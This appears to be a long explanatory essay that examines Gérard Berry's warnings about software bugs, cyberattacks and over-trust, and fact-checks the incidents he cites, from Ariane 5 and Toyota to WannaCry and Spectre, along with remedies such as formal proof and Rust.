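# Gérard Berry on the dangers of AI: software bugs, attacks and the fear of superintelligence

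## Who Gérard Berry is and where he has spoken about risk

Gérard Berry (born 1948) is a French computer scientist who has warned the public about bad software since at least the 1990s. He counts faulty programs and weak protection against attack among the great dangers of computing. He attributes both to human error, because a machine does exactly what people tell it to do. He barely mentions artificial intelligence among the dangers, and has complained that the media associate it with miracles and fears that have little to do with reality.

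### From a toy car to aircraft software

Berry discovered computers as a student at the École polytechnique in 1968 and spent the 1970s on the mathematics of programming. The project that shaped his later views began in 1982, when colleagues in his laboratory were building a miniature self-driving car for a race. He told Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, that the programming languages of the day were useless for the car because they had no way to deal with time and events. A programmer could reason about how long a calculation took, but not about how time passed for the car.

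Berry's solution was to assume that the computer responds to every event in zero time, which makes programs much simpler to write. No real computer is that fast, but it only has to keep up with the process it controls. In a long career interview, *Entre recherche et industrie, langages et inter-section des sciences* (Schafer, 2014), Berry explained the other half of the idea, which is that metres and wheel turns can serve as clocks just as well as seconds. The car came second in the race, behind one built by some teenagers, but the language, Esterel, continued after the race.

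Dassault Aviation adopted Esterel while it was working on the Rafale fighter, and its engineers wanted proofs about their programs as well as tests. Esterel Technologies was founded in 2000, and Berry was its chief scientist from 2001 to 2009. The company bought Scade, a set of tools built on Lustre. Lustre is a related language from Grenoble that Airbus used for part of the A380. Ansys, an American maker of engineering software, bought Esterel Technologies in 2012. Berry told Schafer that by 2014 the newest version of Scade had 250 customers in aviation, rail and other industries.

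Berry came to the public debate from a part of the industry where the law demands strong evidence that software works, and much of what he says amounts to asking why other industries are allowed to provide weaker evidence. Readers may want to keep in mind that he also spent eight years at a company that sold the remedy he recommends, though he left well before he made the statements about AI discussed here.

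Berry taught at the Collège de France, a Paris institution whose lectures are open to anyone. In *Pourquoi et comment le monde devient numérique*, he described his 2007–08 lectures as its first computer science course. According to the Collège's page *Algorithmes, machines et langages*, he held two one-year chairs and then, from 2012 to 2019, its first permanent chair in computer science. In 2014 the CNRS, the French national research organisation, gave him its gold medal, the country's most prestigious scientific award.

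### Programs, bugs and proofs

An algorithm is a method of calculation. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is to keep subtracting the smaller from the larger until the two are equal. From 12 and 18 you get 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. A program is the much more detailed text that makes a computer carry out the method. In *Où va l’informatique ?*, Berry (2019) warned his audience not to confuse algorithms with programs. A specification states what the program is supposed to do, which here could be to return the largest number that divides two given positive whole numbers.

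A bug is an error in a program. Suppose the programmer forgot that somebody might type a zero. Given 12 and 0, the program subtracts 0 from 12, gets 12, and repeats the subtraction forever. The computer is working properly and following its instructions. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Berry called the computer "the most extraordinary error amplifier ever built", since it has no common sense to catch a wrong command. He once made the point to schoolchildren by playing a robot. One child told him to lift his left leg, another told him to lift his right, and he fell on the floor.

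Testing means running the program on some inputs and checking the output. The pairs (12, 18) and (7, 7) would pass, as would a million others, and the zero bug would still be there. Berry likes to cite the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that a test can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. Marie-Claude Gaudel, a specialist in the theory of testing, was more precise at a 2025 session, which Meyer, Berry and colleagues (2025) describe in *La programmation*. A finite set of tests can stand in for all possible inputs only under assumptions, for instance that the program treats all positive numbers alike. If nobody can check the assumptions, the testers should at least report them with the results.

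Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, preferably with a machine checking the proof. The proof for Euclid's method is short. When m is larger than n, the pair (m − n, n) has the same greatest common divisor as (m, n), so no step changes the answer. Each step also makes the sum m + n smaller while both numbers stay positive, so the subtractions must end. They end only when the two numbers are equal, and that number is then the answer. The proof covers every pair of positive numbers but not zero, which the specification excluded.

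For real software, the specification is often the hard part. Berry (2023), in *Le logiciel, sa construction et ses bugs*, called it a nest of bugs because specifications tend to be very large and engineers still lack good languages for writing them. In his lecture slides, Berry (2019), in *Compléments et réponses aux questions*, noted that computer scientists learned only fairly recently how to say precisely what it means for a program to solve a problem, and later still how to verify it in some cases. Verification is also limited in principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and similar results hold for nearly every interesting question about what programs do. An automatic verifier must therefore sometimes give an inconclusive result.

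French distinguishes *sûreté*, translated here as "safety", from *sécurité*, translated here as "security". Safety means correct behaviour in all cases, and security means protecting data and systems against attack. The two overlap in practice because attackers can exploit a small bug that has bothered no user for years. In his 2023 talk, Berry rated the state of safety as not very good and that of security as bad.

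Machine learning fits this scheme awkwardly. Engineers adjust a system to a mass of data instead of writing each rule by hand, so there may be no exact statement of what the system should do, and nothing for a proof to start from. When a correspondent suggested calling machine learning "data-oriented programming", Berry found the term apt. He does not mention superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, in the summary of his last course, at the 2019 seminar or in the 2023 talk. He also does not mention machine consciousness, the idea that a computer system could have experiences of its own, in any of the three.

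### Information is not matter

Berry sets out his general thesis in *L'Hyperpuissance de l'informatique*, which he wrote during a sabbatical and published in October 2017. An English edition, *The Hyperpower of Informatics*, followed in 2021. He argues that the science and industry of the last two centuries dealt with matter, energy and waves, and that schools still train people's instincts on those. Information, by contrast, has no weight, and people can easily store, send and copy it, as Berry (2020) told an audience in New Delhi in *Wy Computing is Turning the World Upside-Down*. The copies are perfect, whatever carries them. The machines that process information are also all alike in principle, so a supercomputer and the controller of a washing machine could do each other's jobs, though they differ in price and speed.

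People who reason about information as if it were matter get things backwards, and Berry calls the corrections they need "mental inversions". A telephone call used to reveal only whether somebody was at home, but now callers first ask where the person is. His business example is Booking.com, which he says realized that the way to dominate the hotel trade was to own no hotels. In his account, hotels bring trouble because they are matter. The valuable asset is information about who wants to go where around the world, which hoteliers cannot get themselves.

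Berry then argues that people who do not understand why computing is so powerful end up submitting to choices that others have made. He has made this claim more strongly over time. His announcement of his 2018–19 course, which Kuntz (2019) reprinted in *Rubrique multimédia du n° 117*, a column for mathematics teachers, warned that continued misunderstanding would lead France to put up with other people's choices. In *Algorithmes, machines et langages*, a summary of the same course for the Collège's yearbook, Berry (2022) wrote that misunderstanding had long led "us" to submit slavishly. His evidence is mostly French. In 1983 he and his colleague Maurice Nivat gave the government a report on the urgency of teaching computing, and in 2013 they wrote another for the Académie des sciences with practically the same content. Between the two reports, he says, officials talked of computing as a tool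 that people only needed to know how to use.

The part about information is hard to dispute, but the part about submission is less certain, partly because of Berry's own remarks. At the 2019 seminar he said that a factory for the next generation of chips would cost 20 to 30 billion dollars and that even the United States was struggling to keep up, which suggests that Europe's dependence is at least partly a matter of money. He also said that people in Silicon Valley and Korea deliberately keep users passive. If that is right, the places where the choices are made do not owe their lead to a better-informed public.

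The narrower claim that the people in charge need to understand software still holds, and his argument about risk depends on it. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the English edition, Berry (2021) described politicians, industrialists, doctors and lawyers who are constantly surprised by developments that researchers had planned and announced. He wrote that they have since developed fears as well, "some rational, others less so". In 2023 he asked how many members of a company board know what a piece of software is.

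### Where he has said it

Berry's course summaries are the best evidence of what he thinks, since he wrote them himself and had time to choose his words. He also wrote his slides, but they are terse, skip steps and often give figures without sources. They do show where he thinks his competence ends. He helped build the field of programming languages and verification, but he is a well-informed outsider to machine learning. On a 2019 slide about software for neural networks, the kind of system behind most modern machine learning, he admitted that he had never practised it, and he referred a related question to his colleague Stéphane Mallat.

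The richest single text is the write-up of an April 2019 seminar at the École de Paris du management, a forum for managers and researchers. Its wording needs some care, because a rapporteur, Pascal Lefebvre, wrote it and there is no note that Berry checked it. The substance looks sound, since it agrees with Berry's own course summary where the two overlap, for instance on how the World Economic Forum ranks computer attacks among global risks. Lefebvre had also written up an October 1996 seminar on how to hunt bugs. That text, Berry (1996), in *Logiciels*, opens by comparing programming to giving orders to people who are totally stupid and absolutely obedient. Berry was still making that argument more than twenty years later, so it is not a reaction to the recent excitement about AI.

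The text of the 17 January 2023 talk at the Académie des technologies, a French academy for engineering and applied science, is closer to Berry's own words. A writer prepared it, and each speaker approved the transcript of his part. Berry's approval confirms what he meant to say, but not that his facts are right. He is not always consistent even about his own career. He told Schafer that his company bought Scade in 2003, but in 2025 he gave the year as 2002. The slip is trivial, but it is a reason to check the death tolls and costs he cites against other sources.

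The book, which runs to 608 pages in English, is his most considered statement and one of the oldest, since the French text dates from 2017. Press and radio interviews are useful for details of his career and for his vivid phrases, but less useful for his exact positions, because interviewers pick the questions and editors trim the answers. They include the conversation in Communications of the ACM and Canal Académie's November 2017 interview about the book, *Comprendre et maîtriser l’informatisation du monde*. The radio station France Culture also broadcast his final course and some of its seminars in eight episodes.

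### Since ChatGPT

Berry's latest known statement on risk is his talk to the Académie des technologies, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He spoke about bugs, languages and proofs, and named excessive confidence as a weakness of the whole software industry, but did not mention generative AI.

His latest known public appearance was at the same academy on 11 June 2025, where he presented the collective book *The French School of Programming* and told the story of Esterel again. Meyer and colleagues record that Jean-Marc Jézéquel said in the same session that machine learning makes software's behaviour even harder to control, because nobody knows at design time what the system will later produce. Jean-Pierre Briot said that verification gets harder as programmers hand decisions to AI agents. Berry did not discuss AI there, and he appears to have made no public statement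 on generative AI elsewhere. His known remarks on AI concern systems from 2019 and earlier.

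## Bugs: Berry's argument and the failures he cites

Berry's argument about bugs starts from the stupid and obedient machine he described to managers in 1996. Such a machine adds no mistakes of its own, and a program does not wear out, so an error that shows up after ten years was there all along and somebody must have put it there. According to Berry (2022), in *Le développement du logiciel*, that person may be the programmer, the chip designer, or whoever wrote the operating system or the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions.

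Small mistakes can also have huge effects. Two stray characters can change everything a program does, whereas a mechanical part slightly out of tolerance usually still fits. Berry (2015) illustrated this with a slide showing rows of the letters T, D and G that differ by a letter or two. The letters apparently stand for straight on, right and left. A driver who takes one wrong turn ends up in a different place, even after following the remaining directions perfectly.

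This is close to right for ordinary software. Circuits sometimes fail on their own, for instance when radiation flips a bit of memory, but such faults are much rarer than programming errors. Calling every bug a human error is less useful, though, because it leaves open who made the mistake and how.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in June 1996, shows the difficulty. As Berry told the managers, its guidance units ran code from Ariane 4 that kept storing the rocket's horizontal speed after take-off, although this served no purpose. The code stored the number in 16 bits of memory, which was always enough on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up speed faster, so the number overflowed, and the unit reported a fault and shut down. The backup unit ran the same code and did the same within a fraction of a second. The gyroscopes were working perfectly. The code had worked for the rocket it was written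 for, and arguably the worst mistake came later, when the Ariane 5 team skipped a test with the new trajectory.

### Zero or one

Berry told the 2019 seminar that the IRSN, France's institute for nuclear safety, had once asked him to assess the software that shuts down reactors in an emergency. The institute's scientific council wanted to know the probability that a bug remained. He answered that it was zero if the software had no bug and one if it did. The council objected that every breakdown has a probability between zero and one. Berry then asked for the probability that Pythagoras's theorem is true, and they called the question idiotic. He replied that a program is a theorem and "a theorem never breaks down", so their question was the same as his.

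He was only half right. A program either meets an exact specification or does not, but the council could have been asking either of two sensible questions.

One question is how sure an assessor should be that a program has no bug. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one, and that such a bug would cause a failure in one use out of 1,000. She then runs 1,000 tests, picked at random from the situations the program will meet in service, and it passes them all. A correct program would certainly pass, but a faulty one would pass with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Her probability of a bug should therefore fall from 50% to 0.37 / (0.37 + 1), which is 27%. After 5,000 clean tests it should be below 1%. Her estimate changes because she has learned more about the program, even though the program is the same. Pythagoras's theorem gets a probability near one because mathematicians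 have proved it, so the comparison only works for software that somebody has proved correct.

The other question is how often the program will fail, and for many purposes that rate is what matters. The Euclid program that loops forever on a zero definitely has a bug, but if one user in 10,000 types a zero, it fails once in 10,000 uses.

Berry had a better argument in 1996, which would have been a more useful answer for the nuclear council than the one about Pythagoras. He said only that the probability of bugs has no very precise meaning because bugs are so erratic. The Ariane bug never caused a failure on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's trajectory it would have caused one every time, and Berry remarked that a hundred rockets would all have blown up in the same place. A failure rate measured in one use can therefore be useless in another. Duplication does not help much either. Two independent valves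 that each fail once in 1,000 uses fail together once in a million, but a bug that makes one copy of a program fail makes the other fail too.

Berry also cites the failure of a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991, when it missed an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth has no exact binary form, so each tick was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error grew to 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre. Berry gives the same error but mistakenly places Dhahran in Iraq and puts the running time at 110 hours. The arithmetic fits the 100 hours that US congressional auditors reported. Restarting the system every few hours would have kept the error negligible.

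### The program that failed on Wednesdays

Berry tells of a financial company whose program started properly every morning except one day a week. According to the documentation, the system wrote the name of the day into an eight-character area at start-up, so the programmers reserved that much space. The next cell in memory held the operator's answer to a question. A "y" meant starting in maintenance mode, and an empty cell meant a normal start.

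| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Maintenance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | M | o | n | d | a | y | | | |
| Thursday | T | h | u | r | s | d | a | y | |
| Wednesday | W | e | d | n | e | s | d | a | y |

Every English day name ends in "y", but only "Wednesday" has nine letters. Its last letter was written into the maintenance cell, and the program treated it as a command. Engineers call this memory corruption, and attackers can use the same kind of overwriting to break into systems.

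The example supports Berry's view that the machine was not at fault, but it also shows that proof does not catch every error. The programmers followed the documentation, which was wrong, and a proof that assumed every name fitted into eight characters would have succeeded. Checking the length of the name would have caught the error, as would testing all seven days.

### Toyota

Berry relies most heavily on Toyota, but most of his account needs correcting. In 2023, he said a failure in its engine software in 2015 had killed 89 people and cost the company more than 2.5 billion dollars in fines, plus several billion after class actions. He also said the cars took off at full speed, even with the handbrake on, and that nothing could stop them.

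The figure of 89 comes from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It was the number of deaths alleged, as of May 2010, in complaints about sudden acceleration in Toyotas since 2000. NHTSA had not established what caused them. By that summer it had confirmed a vehicle fault in only one fatal crash, in which a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal and four people died in California in 2009.

The money has little to do with software either. In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay 1.2 billion dollars to settle a criminal case over its misleading statements to the public about floor mats and sticking pedals. A separate class-action settlement with owners, mostly over the lost value of their cars, was worth up to about 1.6 billion. Berry may have added the two together, called the total a fine and then counted the class action again. The year 2015 does not match any of the main events.

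NHTSA also asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. In February 2011 NASA's engineers reported finding no electronic fault that could explain the large throttle openings in the complaints. They added that the system was too complex for anyone to prove that it could not cause them.

The best evidence for Berry came later, at a trial in Oklahoma. A 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger. Bookout had pulled the handbrake and left long skid marks, which may be where Berry's detail comes from. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code, told the jury that one task in the program both controlled the throttle and ran many of the safeguards. He said that if something corrupted the memory that kept this task running, the throttle could stay open while those safeguards stopped working. He called the safety design "a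 house of cards" and said that NASA had wrongly believed the memory was protected against such corruption. In October 2013 the jury found against Toyota and awarded three million dollars, and the company settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

Berry presents Barr as an expert of the American justice system, but the plaintiffs had hired him. Barr showed that the software could fail in this way. He did not show that it had done so in Bookout's car, because such a failure may leave no trace. The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not. In his 2019 slides, Berry wrote of "potential" causes of memory corruption, but by 2023 he was telling his audience that memory overflows had caused the crashes.

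Berry should drop the figure of 89 deaths. Even without it, Toyota looks bad, because it sold cars with software so tangled that neither NASA nor a court could settle what the software had done. That supports demanding better evidence before cars go on sale, however many people died.

### The Boeing 737 Max

Berry is more careful about the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. He said the cause was a flaw in the design of the whole system, not a software bug. The accident investigations largely support this. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. The program did what Boeing had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded.

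The aircraft also had an ordinary bug, though it did not cause the crashes. The warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes, because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing had known this since 2017.

The distinction is sound, but it weakens Berry's case for aviation as the industry that takes software seriously. American regulators had certified this aircraft, and certification can't be relied on to catch problems that regulators don't ask about.

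### Trains and a compiler

The main successes Berry cites come from Paris. Jean-Raymond Abrial developed the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical specification, turn it into a program step by step, and prove that each step preserves what came before. Berry said in 2019 that the software for the automatic metro lines 1 and 14 had never needed testing, because engineers had verified it mathematically. In 2023 he said the first such industrial system was on the RER A, a regional line through Paris, where Abrial had also worked.

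The transport authority did not accept proofs easily. A participant in the 1996 seminar recalled that its safety committee used to check every case when the controls were electrical relays. It could not do this with software, and it held up the opening of a line (he said the RER B). The transport minister's side brought in Abrial, but the committee could not follow his explanation, and the minister overruled the committee. It had to take the proof on trust, so the episode is a poor example of rigour, even if the method was right.

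"Never needed testing" is also too strong. For line 14, which opened in 1998, the engineers skipped the usual tests of individual pieces of the proved software, but they still tested the assembled system and ran trains on the track. Those tests found no bugs in the proved part, which supports Berry's argument better than an untested system would.

CompCert, a C compiler, is his other favourite. Xavier Leroy and his team proved that the machine instructions it produces behave as the C program prescribes. Berry said in 2019 that CompCert had been shown to contain no errors, while its competitors still had plenty. In 2023 he added that the American project Csmith had found hundreds of bugs in C compilers, but none in CompCert.

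Csmith generates random C programs, runs them through several compilers and compares the results. If two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong. When its developers at the University of Utah published their results in 2011, they reported bugs in CompCert, so Berry is wrong that it had no errors. Some were in the part that first reads the C text, which Leroy's team had not yet proved correct. Another was in the final stage, where CompCert could produce instructions containing numbers too large for the chip, because the team's mathematical model of the chip left out that limit. The result is still a striking success for proof, because six years of processor time found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages.

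### Remedies, and who would apply them

Berry's easiest remedy is a better programming language. C lets a program write past the end of its reserved memory, and Berry recommends Rust because it prevents such errors without making programs slow. In ordinary Rust, the Wednesday program would have stopped with an error message instead of silently entering maintenance mode. The failure would still have disrupted the company, but someone would have found the bug that same morning.

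Berry also wants wider use of tools that analyse a program without running it. He told his 2019 audience that existing tools could detect the kind of errors Barr described. One technique, abstract interpretation, analyses a simplified version of the program. It might record only that a day's name has between six and nine letters, rather than trying each name, then compare that range with the eight reserved cells and raise an alarm. Because of this simplification, it sometimes raises alarms about harmless code.

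Berry wants compulsory certification for cars, as in aviation. In 2019 he said that cars faced no such requirement for safety or security. That was too sweeping even then, since European approval rules already required safety documentation for electronic braking and steering. Europe has since added rules on cybersecurity and software updates, which have applied to all new cars since July 2024, but they mostly concern how the manufacturer works. Aviation certification involves much closer examination of the code itself. It doesn't require proofs, but its main software standard lets manufacturers use them in place of some tests.

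When asked in 2023 whether the law should require proofs for all software, Berry said it was impossible because proving a program takes more skill than writing one, too few people can do it, and programmers constantly produce millions of lines of code. He would reserve proofs for critical parts and have everyone else at least check for overflows. He prefers that they do this from the start, since he thinks the work is ten times harder once the program exists.

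The supply of code has since grown. *Intelligence artificielle et développement logiciel* (2025), an article in 1024, the bulletin of the French computing society, describes how development teams suddenly adopted generative AI on a large scale during 2024. The tools complete whole blocks of code, or quickly produce a program that seems to solve the problem. Berry's rule about human error fits such code less neatly, and the same is true of learned systems that nobody specified line by line. The computer still follows its instructions exactly, but no person wrote the faulty line, and at most someone accepted it without checking it enough.

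AI has also begun to supply what Berry said was missing. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems produced long proofs in Lean, one of the proof assistants on his 2022 list. In a 2018 seminar that Berry summarised, Yves Bertot explained that confidence in a machine-checked proof can come only from confidence in the checking program at the core of the assistant. An AI's proof can therefore be trusted as much as a professor's, provided that somebody checks which assumptions it uses and that it proves the right statement.

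So Berry's "impossible" now looks too pessimistic about the work of writing proofs. Deciding what to prove is harder, and a flawless proof of the wrong specification would not have saved the Wednesday program or the 737 Max. AI can draft specifications too, but someone who knows the business still has to judge whether they describe what people need. Berry observed in 1996 that defining what Ariane should do is not very complicated, unlike defining what a large management program should do. His later slides include the failure of Louvois, the French army's payroll system. Even if proofs had been easy to produce, someone would still have had to work out what each soldier was owed.

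## Attacks, misuse and over-trust: the incidents Berry cites

The Euclid program that loops forever on a zero seldom fails, because few users type a zero, but an attacker who wants to block it will type one every time. A low failure rate does not protect against someone looking for the failure, which is a large part of why Berry rates security worse than safety.

In his lecture *Les questions scientifiques de la sécurité informatique*, Berry (2019) said that most security flaws come from ordinary bugs, though he apologised at the end for his probable mistakes because he was not a specialist. Typical examples are memory errors like the one in the Wednesday program. The usual tests of a program's functions often miss such errors. In 2023, Berry said that each release of macOS, Windows or even Linux contains between 5 and 30 known bugs of this sort, and probably many more that nobody has reported.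 These bugs mattered little until people began to exploit them, and by then much of the software had become too hard to reread and repair.

In his course summary, Berry described managers and manufacturers as too often ignorant of security, and attackers as very competent and well organised. Even attackers with little skill can buy ready-made kits from criminals, and in 2023 Berry put the price of a flaw on the dark web at 50 euros and up.

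The flaws sold at that price are probably old ones, which only work on machines that haven't been updated. New ones are expensive. In January 2019 the broker Zerodium was offering up to two million dollars for a new way to take over an iPhone. Cheap attacks are still a serious problem because so many machines are out of date.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It was ransomware, a program that locks files so that attackers can demand money. Berry told the 2019 seminar that it had hit 83 hospitals in England and that some had to evacuate their patients. He said all the hospitals' computers ran Windows XP, an old system that Microsoft had long advised people to abandon.

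Most of this is wrong in detail. According to *Investigation* (2017), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts, which often run several hospitals each. WannaCry locked 34 of these trusts out of devices, and the other 46 had trouble for reasons such as shutting down their own systems as a precaution. Five hospitals diverted ambulances, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, but no trust reported harm to a patient. The auditors mention no evacuations.

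Most of the infected devices used Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Windows XP ran on about 5% of the health service's equipment, so it was not the main problem either. Microsoft had released a fix in March, and the health service's IT body had twice told trusts to install it. Berry's own lecture slides recommend installing updates immediately, which is a better lesson for this case. Hospitals could not always do so, because some scanners had XP built in and only the manufacturer could update them. The hospital's only defence was to isolate those scanners from the network.

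Berry also said that Saint-Gobain, the French building materials group, lost 200 million euros "in this same attack", but it was a different one. Saint-Gobain (2017) dated its attack to 27 June, more than six weeks after WannaCry, and Forgepoint Capital, an investment firm, lists the group among the victims of NotPetya. The company estimated that the attack cost it about 220 million euros in sales and 65 million in operating income in the first half of the year. Berry's figure is close to the lost sales but about three times the lost operating income.

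The confusion may come from a story in his February lecture. In it, a partly fictional IT director finds that WannaCry has locked all his XP computers, then that the machine tools have stopped, and then that the backups don't work because nobody had tested them at full scale. A week later the chief executive puts the cost at 200 million euros. The same slides list WannaCry and NotPetya as separate attacks. By April, either Berry in his talk or the rapporteur in his notes had apparently mixed up the story with the real company.

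The mix-up matters because the two attacks require different defences. Prompt updates would have stopped WannaCry. Attackers first got NotPetya into companies by tampering with tax software that firms in Ukraine used, so those companies caught it from a program they had good reason to trust. It also destroyed data instead of holding it for ransom, and Fortune (2018) called it a weapon. The British and American governments attributed it to Russia. Against an attacker like that, a company also needs working backups and a network that keeps one infected office from bringing down the rest.

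### Power grids, cars and pacemakers

Berry complains that the press mostly covers data thefts, while attacks on energy networks, hospitals, cars and pacemakers are especially dangerous and largely unknown to the public. As an example of theft, he cites the 773 million pairs of addresses and passwords that someone found on a hackers' site in January 2019, six of which were his. An attack that disables a car's brakes on a motorway is more serious because it can kill, whereas a stolen password can be changed.

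In support, Berry showed a 2019 ranking by the World Economic Forum that put attacks on infrastructure third among the major economic dangers and data theft fourth. That order is from the Forum's 2018 report; the 2019 report put data theft fourth and cyber-attacks fifth. The 2018 order is also based on how likely a panel thought the risks were, not how much damage they would do, so it doesn't support the claim that the physical attacks are worse.

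His individual cases are better evidence, though they vary a lot:

| Case | What Berry said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid | An attack paralysed part of it | True. In December 2015 about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| Jeep Cherokee | Researchers could take total control through the car radio | Nearly. In 2015 two researchers cut the engine's power on a motorway from miles away, but could steer only in reverse |
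| Pacemakers | Most contain thousands of mostly trivial security holes | Misleading. A 2017 study counted over 8,000 known flaws in the equipment doctors use to adjust pacemakers |

The attackers of Ukraine's power grid tricked employees into opening infected documents, stole passwords and then used the operators' own remote controls. They did not rely mainly on a clever bug. Engineers restored the power by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand, which they could do only because the grid still had manual switches.

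The Jeep researchers did not want to hurt anyone, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The evidence of danger to heart patients also comes from demonstrations. Former US vice-president Dick Cheney's defibrillator was modified for fear of an assassination. In an article about him, Le Quotidien du Médecin wrote that researchers had shown since 2008 that they could secretly reprogram such implants. Nobody in the United States had reported a real attempt.

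Berry is right about the worst case, but so far the physical attacks he cites have mostly caused financial losses and delays. Data theft can also do irreversible harm. Berry mentions on one of his slides the leak of medical data on 14,000 HIV patients in Singapore, who could not change their diagnosis as they could a stolen password.

### Correct chips that leak secrets

Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that researchers made public in January 2018, are the hardest cases for Berry's view that security problems are mostly ordinary bugs. A modern processor is much faster than its memory and would spend most of its time waiting if it didn't predict what the program will do next and work ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays for a while in a small, fast memory called a cache. Another program can infer what the data was by measuring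 how quickly the processor responds.

The processor still meets its specification, which covers the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. A proof that it meets the specification would therefore have missed the flaw, as with the 737 Max. Berry praised Everest, a project to build mathematically verified software for secure web connections, and noted that its proofs cover everything except hidden channels of this kind.

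Berry overstated the extent of the problem when he told the seminar that all microprocessors had such channels and that they gave access to all of a user's memory. Simple chips that don't run instructions before knowing whether they are needed are immune to both attacks, and Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors. He did say that the channels were difficult to use, and no major theft through either flaw is publicly known.

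### Tools that work as intended

Misuse is a separate problem from bugs and attacks, because even a perfectly secure network will deliver a lie as reliably as the truth. Berry says much less about how to solve the problem of misuse.

Answering audience questions in February 2019, Berry said that every powerful technology can do both good and harm. Gunpowder had many peaceful uses but also improved warfare, and the science used to make medicines is also used to make poisons. He said the balance between benefit and harm is hard to see before a technology spreads and hard to correct afterwards, but that keeping things as they were is rarely better.

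One correspondent had praised computing for letting people all over the world build things together. Berry replied that false news and hate speech grow in the same way. Somebody starts them, sometimes with care, and many others add to them. He said that the Internet's designers had wanted a world of freedom and cooperation, and that this world exists but its opposite is becoming dominant.

Berry gave no evidence for "dominant", and a month earlier he had spent several slides on Wikipedia, Linux and other cooperative projects. The comparison is useful because it explains why the problem is so hard. The features that help volunteers write an encyclopedia, such as free copying and easy contribution, also help a rumour spread, and nobody can remove them as they would a bug. Berry answers that there is no hope of improvement without understanding the real causes, which is true but doesn't tell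 a government or a company what to do.

### Over-trust, from the developer to the customer

Developers, clients and users all show the excessive confidence that Berry complained of in 2023. Developers work fast, test a little, release the product as soon as possible, and wait for complaints before correcting it. The clients who order software often know nothing about it. Users tolerate faults in software that they would never accept in hardware.

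Releasing early makes sense for a photo app, since a fault does little harm and the next update removes it. Berry calls bugs in phone apps half annoying and perhaps funny, and reserves "unacceptable" for software that controls dangerous processes. Problems start when a company develops that kind of software the way it would a phone app, and nobody on the buyer's side knows enough to object.

IT departments can also trust the wrong things. The old-fashioned IT director in Berry's lecture delays updates because they might break something, believes that old systems are the best, and keeps his backup tapes in a safe that resists fire and water. Each of these habits once had a reason, but together they make him an easy target for attackers.

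To show the customer's side, Berry cited a story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC about identical twin sisters who sent their DNA to five companies to learn where their ancestors came from. They got five quite different results, and on his slide Berry listed the algorithms as the suspected cause. The CBC also reported that no company gave the two sisters exactly matching results.

Companies can give different answers without a bug. Each compares a customer's DNA with its own collection of samples and draws its own borders between regions, so "Italian" may not mean the same thing at two firms. Different answers for twins at the same company are harder to excuse. Comparing ten tests showed how little the precise percentages meant, but a customer who buys only one test has no reason to doubt them.

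### Drivers and reactor operators

Berry does not want people to trust machines less in every case. When a participant in the 2019 seminar said that an average driver anticipates danger better than a self-driving car, he disagreed and called humans rather unfit to drive, because good braking means treating each wheel differently according to the road surface, which would take four pedals, too many for a driver with two legs. He expected the remaining difficulty, the mixture of human and automatic drivers, to disappear once all cars were autonomous and communicated with each other.

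Braking is a narrow task that engineers can specify well, so it is weak evidence about driving through a town. Later evidence supports Berry better. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Serious crashes are rare, so the exact figure is uncertain. But these cars shared the road with human drivers, a mixture Berry had been too pessimistic about. His fleet of communicating cars could also be vulnerable to attack, like the Jeep he had described earlier in the same session, since every connection gives attackers another possible way in.

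He added that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl came from human error, not technical failures, though the official inquiries found both kinds of cause.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, pumps stopped and a relief valve then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators assumed the valve was shut. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut the flow because they thought the reactor had too much water. The presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if they had left the emergency pumps alone. That conclusion supports Berry, but the commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room.

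Chernobyl is a worse case for him. In 1986 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly blamed the operators, who had broken rules and switched off safety systems during a test. In 1992 the group revised its account to give much more weight to the reactor's design. The reaction could speed up as the cooling water turned to steam. The control rods had graphite tips, so inserting them could briefly increase the power in part of the reactor before reducing it. The emergency shutdown, a kind of system Berry was later asked to assess in France, probably helped set off the explosion, and nobody had properly warned the operators of the risk.

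Berry could still call the error human because engineers designed the rods. But then every machine failure is a human error, as he says of bugs, and the two accidents no longer favour automation. Automating a task removes the operator's mistakes but keeps the designer's, which then repeat in every copy of the system. Whether this makes the task safer depends on how well the designers understood it, and for driving we can measure safety in crashes per mile.

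### Remedies, and AI that looks for flaws

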